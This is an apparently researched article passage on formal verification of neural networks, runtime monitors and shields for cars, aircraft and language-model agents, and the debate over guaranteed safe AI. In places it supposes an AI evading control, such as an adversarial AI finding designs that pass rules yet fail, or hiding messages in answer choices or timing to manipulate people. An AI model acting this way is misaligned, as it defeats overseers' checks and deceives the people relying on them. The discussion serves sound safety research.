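Transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, are harder to bound than the networks above because they multiply quantities that both depend on the input and use smooth functions instead of functions with a single bend. The vision transformers in the competition have two or three layers because their designers shrank them to make verification possible.

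Memory is another constraint. A linear bound on one unit in terms of the car's camera image has a coefficient for each of the image's 1.8 million numbers. Bounds on 10,000 units therefore need 18 billion coefficients, which take up 72 gigabytes at four bytes each. The largest graphics card available to competitors had 24 gigabytes. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) adapts techniques from training large models to divide this work among several processors.

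In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) have come closest to verifying a complete language model, using the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. A language model turns each token, a word or part of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers let every number in the embeddings vary by up to 0.002 and tested whether they could certify that the model's choice of next token would stay the same. They succeeded for 45 of 50 texts when they compared only the 20 most likely tokens, and for 20 texts when they compared the full vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

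By the researchers' own calibration, the changes these certificates cover are at most 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so each certificate covers no actual sentence besides the original. Part of the bound is also estimated from samples and multiplied by a safety factor of 2, so it is not strictly a proof. A search for counterexamples in 450 cases found none, which is reassuring but does not rule them out.

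In September 2026, Ladner and Althoff wrote in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that verifiers did not yet scale to a full language model, and they analysed GPT-2 one layer at a time. Dolcetti and colleagues note that new language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters. A model with 100 billion is about 800 times the size of this GPT-2 and over a million times the size of the competition's vision transformers.

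### What more computing would not solve

A computer fast enough to check every case could settle any local robustness question about the car's network, but local robustness covers few of the changes that happen on a road. If the camera moves slightly to the left, a pixel at the edge of the stop sign may turn from white to red. That is a much larger change than any local robustness proof allows for a single pixel, though the scene is practically the same. One competition benchmark describes changes by the camera's movement instead, and the winner settled 99 of its 100 questions, but those movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre.

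Verifiers can prove properties much closer to safety when each input has a clear meaning, such as position or speed. The drone result concerns stability in flight, and another benchmark tests whether a controller stays within safe limits when it starts from any state in a bounded region. The winner settled all 12 of that benchmark's questions. These networks have between two and six inputs. The restriction to local robustness therefore arises with camera images and text, where nobody can write the property that matters in terms of the input numbers.

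In their agenda for cars, drones and robots, Zheng and colleagues also argue that safety requirements concern objects and the relations between them, not pixels or a network's internal values. An end-to-end network has no variable designed to mean "pedestrian", and adding computing power does not create one.

A partial remedy is to put an image generator in front of the network. In one competition benchmark, the generator takes a distance and four numbers describing the surroundings, and produces a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the image. The two form a single network with five inputs, and the verifier checks that the estimate stays close to the input distance. The winner proved this for eight of 21 cases and found counterexamples in 12. Such a proof concerns a meaningful quantity, but it covers only images the generator can produce,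 and someone still has to show that those images resemble what the camera will see.

Rounding is a different kind of obstacle, which the small network can illustrate. Over the real numbers, y is greater than 0 whenever x2 is, because y equals either 2·x2 or x1 + x2. Now suppose x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.00000001 in 32-bit arithmetic, which many networks use. The closest numbers to 1 that this format can store are about 0.00000006 below it and 0.00000012 above it. The computer therefore rounds both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 to 1, and y comes out as 0, so the property fails on the machine even though the proof over the real numbers is correct.

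Engineers can often avoid this by proving a stronger property with a margin larger than any possible rounding error. PyRAT, which came third in the competition, can allow for rounding in its own calculations when it runs on an ordinary processor. But because rounding depends on the order of additions, a proof about exact machine behaviour holds only for a particular combination of hardware and software. In the competition, two verifiers could therefore give contradictory answers and both be arguably right. The organisers now check every counterexample with fixed versions of the software, but they concede that borderline cases may still come out differently on another machine.

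### Training networks to be verifiable

Networks are easier to verify if developers train them to have tight bounds, as they did for several networks in the competition, including the drone controller. Ordinary training reduces the loss on each original image. Verifiable training, usually called certified training, propagates bounds for a set of altered images and reduces the loss for the worst output within those bounds. In the small network, it would adjust the weights to raise the computed lower limit of −1, even though the true minimum is already 0. This training therefore favours weights that are easy to analyse.

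Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers with a mixture of this worst-case loss and the loss on images altered to fool the network. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each. These are the results for three of them, with pixel values running from 0 to 1:

| Images | Largest change to any pixel value | Correct on unaltered images | Correct and proved robust | No answer after 1,000 seconds |
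|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 200 classes | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

This is a large improvement in what verifiers can prove. Manginas and colleagues tested driving networks that had no special training, and the proofs failed for every image at a change of 0.001. Here about two-thirds of the images pass at a change of 2/255, which is nearly eight times as large, although the tasks differ. These proofs also require the label to be correct, so a network cannot score well by being consistently wrong.

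Making the network robust to these changes lowers its accuracy. Conventionally trained networks classify more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so even at the smaller change this network makes at least three times as many mistakes on ordinary pictures. Dolcetti and colleagues consider this loss a barrier to practical use. It would be a bad trade for the car, which would misread more ordinary signs in exchange for protection against tiny changes to pixel values. Such changes are rare on the road unless someone makes them deliberately.

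### Certificates from random samples

Another reply gives up certainty in exchange for scale. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to an image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that if the most common answer has a probability of at least p, it stays the most common for every altered image within a distance of

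R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Distance is Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. The guarantee works because a small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the new distribution mostly overlaps the old one.

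Suppose σ = 0.25 and the car's network labels all 1,000 noisy copies of an image "stop sign". By the 3/N rule, p is at least 0.997 with 95% confidence. Φ⁻¹(0.997) is about 2.75, so R is about 0.69. The trials are independent here because the program draws the noise itself.

The method needs only the network's outputs, so it works on networks of any size or design. Cohen and his co-authors applied it to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and certified a correct answer for 49% of the test images at a distance of 0.5. That is well beyond what exact verifiers have done with networks of that size.

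The guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to the original network. To take that vote on 30 images a second, a car would have to run its network 30,000 times a second. The certified distance would allow one pixel value to change by 0.69, but if the change is spread evenly over all 1.8 million values, each can change by only about 0.0005, an eighth of one brightness step. This kind of certificate still covers only local robustness.

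### Proofs built on an understanding of the network

Interpretability research tries to work out what the parts of a trained network do. If it succeeds, its explanations could shorten a proof and provide the missing variables.

Suppose a small transformer receives four numbers from 1 to 64 and should output the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running the network on all of them would prove its exact accuracy, but this is impractical for longer inputs. Suppose an analysis of the weights then shows that the network gives most of its attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. A proof can use this to bound how much a smaller number could interfere with a larger one, and there are only 2,016 such pairs.

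Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies for 151 small transformers trained to find the largest number. More faithful explanations of the networks led to tighter bounds on accuracy, and shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding. The proofs cover performance over all inputs, which is far more than local robustness. The main difficulty was that no explanation fits a trained network exactly. Each part of an explanation is slightly off, in no particular pattern, and a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which all these errors add up.

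Zhang and colleagues apply a more limited version of the idea to GPT-2. Earlier research had identified two of its attention heads, components that determine which tokens the model draws information from, as detectors of repeated words. They checked whether each head's strongest attention would stay on the same token when the embeddings changed by up to 0.0005. They proved this for one head on all 60 test sentences. For the other, they proved it on only one sentence, although that head attended most strongly to the expected word in 36 of the unaltered sentences. The failed proofs don't show that the second head is unstable, but they are a reason not to rely on it in a larger argument.

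Researchers often train a second network to supply variables for a specification. It re-expresses a layer's values as a short list of active features that people can label. If one feature reliably meant "pedestrian", a specification could refer to it. However, Ladner and Althoff found that such features change easily. With one kind of feature network for GPT-2, replacing one word with a synonym could change more than half of the 20 strongest features in the worst-affected layer. When they retrained the feature network for one layer using a worst-case loss, the proven upper limit on its mismatch with GPT-2 fell by about 90%. Even then, they could prove stability under a change of wording for only two or three of the 20 strongest features. Part of the instability comes from GPT-2 itself, whose predicted next token changed for 21% of the one-word substitutions.

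*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) obtains stronger results by altering the model. It replaces a GPT-2 mechanism that handles quotation marks with a short symbolic program and adjusts the rest of the network so that it cannot bypass the program. A solver can then prove that the mechanism works as described on a fixed set of 1,280 prompts. The proof does not apply to the original GPT-2. It became possible because the researchers added explicit structure to the network, which the direct approach had set out to avoid.

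## The case for verified limits around an unverified system

Engineers might not need to verify or alter the network if a separate component can stop it from doing harm. That component would only have to keep the car within stated limits, such as stopping before the line at a stop sign. It can be far smaller than the network, so a complete proof about it is realistic. The network would still control everything else.

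*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that the proof gets no harder as the network grows, and that engineers don't have to repeat it when they change the network. This matters most where the required failure rate is too low to test. Commercial aviation counts a failure as "extremely improbable" at one in a billion flight hours. By the 3/N rule, showing that rate through testing would take about 3 billion flight hours without a failure, and every new version of the network would need the test again.

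### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s. It has three parts:

- A complex controller does the driving. It may be a neural network, and nobody has to verify it.
- A simple backup controller does one thing reliably, such as braking in a straight line until the car stops.
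- A monitor checks the car's situation many times a second and decides which controller is in charge.

Engineers verify only the monitor and the backup. The gatekeeper in guaranteed safe AI is a more ambitious version of the same idea.

In the original design, the backup stays in control permanently once it takes over. This would be impractical for a car that meets dozens of stop signs on one trip. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) returns control to the network when it is safe to do so, and retrains the network during operation so that it makes fewer unsafe choices. The paper applies this method to a ground rover crossing a field of obstacles and to an artificial pancreas.

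### What the proof requires

A monitor that waits until a system reaches a safety limit can act too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not yet violated the safety requirement, but no controller can prevent the crash. They therefore distinguish the states that satisfy the requirement now from the smaller set of states in which the system can go on satisfying it. The monitor has to keep the system in the smaller set, so that the backup can still keep it safe from every state the monitor permits.

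Given this condition, the proof is a short induction:

1. The car starts in a state from which the backup can keep it safe.
2. At each check, the monitor works out where the complex controller's next action could lead. If the backup could still keep the car safe from every possible result, the monitor allows the action.
3. Otherwise the backup takes over at once. The car is still in a state from which the backup can keep it safe, so it stays safe.

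None of these steps refers to how the complex controller works, so the result holds for any network, including a very bad one.

Engineers can sometimes work out a formula for the permitted states in advance. For complicated systems, it is often easier for the monitor to simulate the backup manoeuvre from the current state each time. The simulation can cover only a limited period, so it must end in a state that is safe indefinitely. A car might stop in a safe place, an aeroplane might fly in circles, and a spacecraft might enter an orbit that avoids other objects.

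Such checks can even replace the proof that the backup is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that lets an unverified program propose backup plans and checks each one as the system runs. If a new plan fails, the system carries out the last one that passed. In one case study, a system with neural network controllers provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, even though the controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands.

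### The stopping distance

Suppose the car approaches a stop sign at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). Its backup controller can slow it by 5 metres per second every second, and the brakes take half a second to respond, during which the car keeps its speed. The distance it needs is

d = v·t + v² / (2a) = 20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 metres

Here v is the speed, t the delay and a the deceleration. The monitor must hand control to the backup by the time the sign is 50 metres away. At 10 metres per second it could wait until the sign is 15 metres away, and at 30 metres per second it would have to act by 105 metres. A monitor that checks ten times a second should add 2 metres to the distance at the original speed, because the car travels that far between checks.

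Now suppose the network that estimates the distance reports 50 metres when the sign is only 44 metres away. The monitor acts exactly when the proof requires. The car covers 10 metres before the brakes respond, which leaves 34 metres for a stop that needs 40. It crosses the line at about 28 km/h and stops 6 metres beyond it. The proof is still correct, but it is about a car that is 50 metres from the sign, so its guarantee no longer applies to the real car.

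If the error were separately shown to be at most 6 metres, as with a perception contract, engineers could set the monitor to act at 56 metres instead of 50. Allowing for a wet road, where the car slows by only 4 metres per second every second, would raise the original 50 metres to 60. Each such allowance makes the monitor intervene earlier.

The backup action must also be safe in its surroundings. Braking to a halt is sensible at a stop sign but dangerous in the fast lane of a motorway. In their agenda on robots and vehicles, Zheng and colleagues list other fallbacks, such as restricting the machine to a smaller area or asking a person to take over. A person may need several seconds to respond, so the car must remain safe while it waits.

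### Shields for reinforcement learning

A system that learns by trial and error has to try actions before it knows which ones are dangerous. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adds a shield that works both during and after training. The shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or replace an unsafe action after the learner has chosen it.

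A program computes the shield from a safety specification and a simplified model of the surroundings. It treats the problem as a game in which the surroundings may make any move the model allows, and finds every state from which the learner can still avoid a violation forever. The shield then blocks any action that might lead out of those states. This is the same condition as in Simplex, but a computer search replaces the formula for stopping distance.

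One of their examples is a water tank that holds up to 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. When the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, whether the valve is open or closed. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield does not allow the valve to open when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds at 2 litres a second could add 6 litres and take a tank at 94 litres to its limit. Once the level is too low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed could drain 3. The program calculated both thresholds from the specification and the model.

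Alshiekh and colleagues also trained a simulated car to drive around a block without hitting a wall. The shield took two seconds to compute. Its only input was which side of the car, if any, was within 60 pixels of a wall. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of the simulation.

When the program computes a shield, it counts any behaviour the model excludes as a win for the learner. The proof therefore does not cover a faulty valve that lets in 3 litres a second, because the model excludes that behaviour. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their method, but they consider it unavoidable, since without one nobody can know which actions are dangerous.

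Sometimes no action is completely safe. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a slippery path beside lava, where the learner can slide in the wrong direction. The paper's tool calculates the lowest achievable probability of ending up in the lava, and the developer sets a threshold for the risk the shield accepts. In another environment, an adversary tries to catch the learner, and the shield assumes the adversary plays as well as possible. The tool generates its model automatically from the simulated environment, so developers do not have to write one, but this method cannot produce a model of a real road.

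### Results from aircraft

The clearest results from real machines come from aviation. F-16 fighter jets have carried the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) since 2014. When it predicts that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. Hobbs and colleagues describe an incident in May 2016, when a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system then took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

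The unverified controller in that case was a person, and Auto GCAS contains no machine learning, as *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out. The incident is therefore evidence that a monitor and a backup can work in service, but not evidence that anyone has put a proved limit around a neural network. The paper nevertheless considers runtime assurance the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers, until engineers can prove more about networks directly.

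A newer system, Guardrails, has a mathematical proof behind it. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report its tests in September 2024 on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. Guardrails does not switch abruptly between the pilot and the backup. It blends their commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, where λ = e^(−βh)

Here h is the safety margin, which is the closest the aircraft would come to any limit if it began the backup manoeuvre now. That manoeuvre is usually a level turn through 180 degrees. The constant β determines how early the system intervenes. If βh is 3, the backup contributes about 5% of the command. When h is 0, λ equals 1 and the backup has full control. At that point the backup is the only action known to be safe, so the condition for the proof is met.

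Over five flights, a pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. Guardrails passed all 14 test points. In one, it kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to fly through both limits. The aircraft bobbed up and down near the lower limit because control kept shifting between the pilot and the backup. A stronger intervention would have reduced this, but Singletary and colleagues wanted the pilot to keep some control.

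In some tests the g-force exceeded its 4 g limit by a fraction of a g. Guardrails never commanded more than 4 g, but the model assumed that the aircraft would approach the commanded value gradually and never overshoot it, and the real aircraft did overshoot. Singletary and colleagues say that a safety margin or a better model would remove the problem.

Fourteen successes would support only a claim that the failure rate is below about 20%, even if the tests were independent. Confidence in Guardrails therefore has to come mainly from the proof and the model, which ignores wind and treats the aircraft as a single point. Guardrails had an advantage over the car because the aircraft's instruments supplied its position and the limits were fixed in advance. The car's monitor depends on an unverified network for the car's distance from the stop sign.

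### Checking the actions of language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by calling software tools, for example to look up a customer's booking or change it. Each call names a tool and gives its inputs in a fixed format, so a program can check the call against rules before executing it. A rule might require the agent to verify a customer's identity before changing a booking. Here the language model is the complex controller, the rule checker is the monitor, and the backup is usually just to refuse the call.

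In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies of ways to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour in such agents. They consider runtime monitoring the most mature approach. One system, AgentSpec, prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents and took only milliseconds to check each rule. Another, Agent-C, enforces rules about the order of actions, and raised the rate at which OpenAI's GPT-5 followed them from 83.7% to 100%.

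Runtime monitoring was also the only approach the survey found in production. The survey's example is LlamaFirewall, which Meta uses. On one benchmark, LlamaFirewall reduced the attack success rate by 90%, to 1.75%. It is not a verified monitor in the Simplex sense, because it relies partly on a detector for malicious prompts and an audit of the agent's written reasoning, neither of which comes with a proof.

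According to the survey, runtime monitoring gives guarantees for only one or a few steps, because a monitor cannot check actions that the model has not yet proposed. The car's monitor also checks only the next action, but its guarantee has no time limit, because the backup can bring the car to rest from every permitted state. Many agents have no such backup. Suppose an agent is moving a passenger to another flight and cancels the old booking first, which the rules allow. It then tries to book a seat that the fare rules forbid, and the monitor blocks the call. No executed call has broken a rule, but the passenger is left without a flight. The monitor could have prevented this only by checking, before the cancellation, that a permitted seat was available.

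No approach in the survey met all five of its criteria: soundness, completeness, scalability, rules that capture the intended meaning, and an agent that stays useful. Methods that verify a whole plan in advance, for example, can be sound, but they need a fixed workflow, and most agents decide what to do as they go. Dantas and colleagues gave seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest certainty rating, mostly because each rests on one or two studies in narrow settings.

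### The verifier tax

When a monitor blocks an unsafe action, the task is still unfinished. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents completed tasks without taking unsafe actions, using 50 simulated airline tasks and 115 retail tasks. It tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in three designs. The simplest ran the model's calls immediately. The other two added a planning step and a verifier that could reject a call and explain why, after which the agent could try again. In one of these two, the verifier also had the company's rules. Each model ran each task three times in each design, for a total of 2,970 episodes.

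A separate program audited the logs for violations, such as changing an order without the customer's confirmation. A task counted as safely completed only if the agent reached the correct result with no violations. The table compares the simplest design with the one whose verifier had the rules.

| Model and tasks | Completed, no verifier | Safely completed, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Safely completed, with verifier |
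|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

On the retail tasks, the verifiers intercepted up to 94.1% of the calls by GPT-OSS-20B that broke a rule, but the model completed almost none of the tasks safely. The designs with verifiers also processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the simplest design, though the planning step accounted for part of the increase. Sah and colleagues call this extra processing the verifier tax, while Dantas and colleagues use the name for the gap between blocking unsafe actions and completing tasks safely.

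The verifier turned few unsafe successes into safe ones, but the study does not show that blocking stopped agents from completing tasks they would otherwise have completed safely. Safe completion was just as rare without a verifier, and in three of the four comparisons it was slightly more common with one. Rejections alone also reduced completion only slightly. Agents completed 18.7% of the tasks in which the verifier rejected something and no other error occurred, compared with 21.3% of those with neither a rejection nor an error.

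Sah and colleagues attribute this to the agents, which often could not find a permitted alternative after a rejection. The verifier may also have contributed. With it, only about 3% of the retail tasks GPT-OSS-20B completed were free of violations. If the verifier had a 94.1% chance of catching each violation independently, an episode would need nearly 60 violations for its chance of being clean to fall to 3%. An episode allowed at most 45 attempts, three in each of 15 turns, so the verifier and the audit were probably not counting the same violations. The verifier was also the same language model as the agent, with different instructions, so the study is weak evidence about rule checkers written in ordinary code. Sah and colleagues leave open whether larger models would recover better from rejections.

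Agent-C's results suggest that enforcing limits need not reduce task completion, at least in some settings. Agent-C uses a solver to steer the model towards a permitted call while the model is still writing, rather than only refusing a forbidden one. In effect, this gives the agent a backup action that still serves the customer. Dantas and colleagues report that GPT-5's task completion score rose from 66.1% to 70.6% with Agent-C, while its compliance reached 100%.

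## The case against expecting guarantees about the physical world

A monitor designed to act 50 metres from a stop sign guarantees nothing if the sign is really 44 metres away when it acts. Sceptics expect a gap like this in every proof about a physical system, and they doubt that anyone can close it for the most serious risks from AI. The fullest version of their case is Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, which criticises both Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal and the guaranteed safe AI framework. Ammann answers the essay in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), arguing that the approach deserves serious investment but not claiming that it will definitely succeed.

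### Symbols and the world

Dickson points out that a proof establishes only what follows from a set of rules, and nobody has a complete set of rules for physics, chemistry or biology that a computer could use to predict real events. He adds that no self-driving car comes with a proof that it cannot crash, even though such a proof would be worth a great deal of money and carmakers already use formal verification on their cars' internal models.

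His main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck on part of the system that worked out the lander's position from images of the ground. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Formal Verification Ensures the Perseverance Rover Lands Safely on Mars*, the tool explored every state of the design and so ruled out bugs "in all legal input scenarios". Dickson calls the verified part software, but it was probably circuit logic. *Pro Tip*, the toolmaker's own account by Hupcey, recommends the method for "flight hardware", and a SIGGRAPH speaker biography says an engineer led the verification of programmable chips for the lander's vision system.

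Dickson's point holds either way, because nobody proved that the parachute would open or that the rover would land. By his figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. If those proportions still held, perfect software would only reduce the failure rate from 50% to 40%.

Ammann accepts that every guarantee is about a model, but replies that the model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model can correctly put an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting its exact value. Engineers can also leave out a lot of detail. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and the robot learned to beat most people. Ammann notes that this approximation had no proven limit on its error. The robot is evidence that simple models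 can work, but it doesn't show that anyone can prove in advance that they will.

Establishing such a limit is the hard part. The car's proof for icy roads assumed that the car can slow by at least 1 metre per second every second. If one road allows only half that, the stopping distance from 50 km/h doubles from 96 metres to 193, and the model was not an over-approximation. Measurements can justify confidence in the assumed minimum, but a proof cannot. Ammann and Dickson don't really disagree about this. Ammann values having the assumption written down where people can inspect it and a monitor can check it, while Dickson would call the result an estimate.

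Omohundro replied to Dickson with the example of bridges. Millions of them stand for decades because engineers follow tested design rules, and an AI could design a new one and attach a proof that it follows the same rules. Anyone could check that proof without trusting the AI. But engineers wrote the rules for designers who want the bridge to stand. An adversarial AI could search for a design that obeys every rule and still collapses. Omohundro concedes that current engineering practice would not withstand a powerful adversary, so he wants much more detailed models.

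### Zero risk or a limit on risk

Dickson writes that most advocates believe they can guarantee a failure rate of 0% for complex AI systems in the physical world. Ammann calls this a false choice between certainty and mere estimates, since a proof can also establish a limit on a probability, for example that a component has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15°C. The guaranteed safe AI framework requires a limit of this kind, the ε in its formula. Dickson's description fits Tegmark and Omohundro better, because they want AI that provably meets its requirements and call this the only path to controllable AGI. The complaint that Dickson attacks a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues made is therefore largely fair.

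He answers that a small probability of failure is not very reassuring when someone is trying to cause the failure. Suppose a terrorist has a 1% chance of tricking a DNA synthesiser into making a dangerous virus. After 300 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A useful limit on the probability of failure would have to cover the whole series of attempts and every strategy the attacker might use. The framework allows such a limit, but only if the model includes everything the attacker could do.

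### Biology, people and open networks

Dickson argues that the threats people worry about most are also the hardest to model. He says that to predict exactly how a new virus would affect someone, a computer would have to simulate the virus and the whole human body for years. The human body has about 36 trillion cells, and in 2022 one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell.

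Ammann replies that ruling out infection takes much less. A program could pair every protein that the virus's DNA codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells, and check whether any pair would let the virus in. With 30 viral proteins and 5,000 surface proteins, there would be 150,000 pairs to check, each involving a tiny patch of cell membrane. If no pair would let the virus in, it cannot infect anyone. The check over-approximates the danger, so it would also reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells too.

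Ammann says the full scheme is beyond current capabilities. Each comparison would have to show that two proteins cannot interact in the relevant way, which is a difficult claim about chemistry. Dickson also points out that DNA can do harm by other routes, such as insertion into a cell's genome.

Omohundro says that he and Tegmark had in mind a synthesiser that makes only the sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board, and that they never proposed a system to determine which DNA is safe. But their 2023 paper said that design software should produce only designs that are provably safe for humans, so Dickson's reading was understandable. The list resolves this dispute, because proving that a machine follows a list requires no model of the human body. The board still has to judge each sequence by other means, and researchers with a new sequence have to wait for its approval.

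Dickson and Ammann disagree even less about chatbots. Dickson doubts that anyone could prove a chatbot will never misinform people, since a true statement can mislead out of context and the developer cannot know where a reader will repeat it. Ammann agrees that natural language is too open for this approach. She also excludes problems that depend on what particular individuals do, unless predicting their average behavior is enough. A power grid operator, for instance, needs to predict total demand but not when one household will boil a kettle. Grids and supply chains are among her preferred applications.

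But she also wants to contain AI that can exploit human psychology, and a reader of her post asked what a sound over-approximation of human psychology would look like. The post contains a partial answer, which is to limit how much the AI can communicate. If a proof shows that a problem has exactly one correct solution, the AI can only give that solution or decline, so each answer conveys at most one bit of information. By contrast, an AI that chooses among 1,024 equally good delivery routes could hide a 10-bit message in its choice.

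Another reader pointed out that this assumes nobody can manipulate a person with fewer than some number of bits. Nobody knows that number, and an AI might also send signals through how long it takes to answer. Much of what people want from AI, such as advice or a draft letter, also has no single correct answer.

Guarantees are also hard to give for computer networks, even though everything on them is digital. Engineers can prove that a program meets its own specification, but a commenter on Dickson's essay asked how they could prove that the program's messages will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database. They would need a model of that database and of every other system the program might reach. A firewall avoids this problem by allowing only certain kinds of message, but an agent that browses the web cannot be so selective.

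What a proof covers can matter even within one product. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) describes five vulnerabilities in CE Labs' cryptographic libraries, which were only partly verified. CE Labs replied that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. The two companies disagree about that, but a customer needs the whole library to be secure.

### Measuring the starting conditions

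Even a perfect model needs data about the present to predict anything. Dickson mentions a project in which Google scientists mapped about one-millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes.

Ammann answers that complete data is essential only for exact predictions. A weight bouncing on a spring, an example from Omohundro's replies to Dickson, shows why. The combined energy of the weight's motion and the stretched spring never increases unless something pushes the weight. Suppose the total is at most 1 joule and the spring's stiffness is 200 newtons per metre. Stretching the spring by x metres stores ½ × 200 × x² joules, so x can't exceed 0.1. We can therefore predict, without knowing where the weight started, that it will stay within 10 centimetres of its resting point as long as nothing pushes it.

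Similarly, if the car's speedometer might be wrong by 1 km/h, the planner can assume 51 km/h instead of 50, which adds about half a metre to the stopping distance on a dry road. But in a chaotic system, small errors grow quickly. A one-millimetre error that doubles every second would exceed a kilometre in 20 seconds. Ammann says her approach suits fields where chaotic dynamics do not dominate. Dickson's objection therefore fails for the spring and the car, but it remains strong for a brain, because nobody has found a quantity that limits a brain's behaviour the way energy limits the spring's.

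### Whether advanced AI will help in time

Dickson expected AI to get better at finding proofs but saw little sign that it would transform modelling or specification. He took artificial general intelligence to mean AI at the level of a human expert, and pointed out that human experts had already spent millions of hours on these problems. He thought only superintelligence would bring about that change, and that by then it would be too late.

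The argument that the work would take too many hours is weak, because a thousand copies of an expert-level AI, working day and night, would put in almost 9 million hours in a year. Ammann expects AI to draft parts of a model and look for its surprising consequences while people audit the result. Dickson's argument about data is stronger, since somebody has to measure how slippery a road is, and thinking can't replace that measurement. AI has also improved at the proofs themselves. Tegmark reports that its success rate at proving existing code correct rose from 68% to 96% in a year.

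### Whether the proof describes this machine

Suppose a manufacturer supplied a proof that its DNA synthesiser cannot make smallpox. Dickson asks how a buyer would know that the machine they received matches the one described in the proof, with no defective part or hidden backdoor. Someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the machine it runs on.

Ammann proposes tamper-resistant hardware and cryptographic certificates that tie a proof to a particular system. Such certificates work well for files. Vehicle, for example, stores a fingerprint of the network that Marabou verified. But a certificate cannot show that a car's brake pads are as good as the ones the engineers measured. Dickson concludes that guarantees about physical systems would need continual inspections, which he doubts leading AI companies would accept. Ammann grants that people must be able to trust the hardware,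 so the remaining dispute is mostly about how much inspection that trust requires and who would agree to it.

### Hatfield-Dodds's objections

Zac Hatfield-Dodds likes formal methods. He maintains Hypothesis, a testing tool with about a million users, and turned down an offer to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he says that even a small model with a few billion parameters is far too large to verify usefully, and that proofs which treat its rounded numbers as real numbers are irrelevant. Ammann and Omohundro largely agree that large models are intractable to verify, and would verify the AI's proposed actions instead.

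He then objects that a world model and a specification only replace one problem with another, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time listing what could go wrong and why. But replacing a problem can help if the new one is easier. For example, engineers can measure a road's grip more easily than they can test everything a car might do. Nobody has yet found an easier problem to substitute in the case of a chatbot and its readers.

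Finally, he criticizes the idea of building only "tool AI", which solves problems without acting. Anyone can turn such a tool into an agent with a short program that repeatedly asks it for the best next action and carries that action out. Omohundro agrees, and says this is why he wants checks built into the equipment an AI might try to use.

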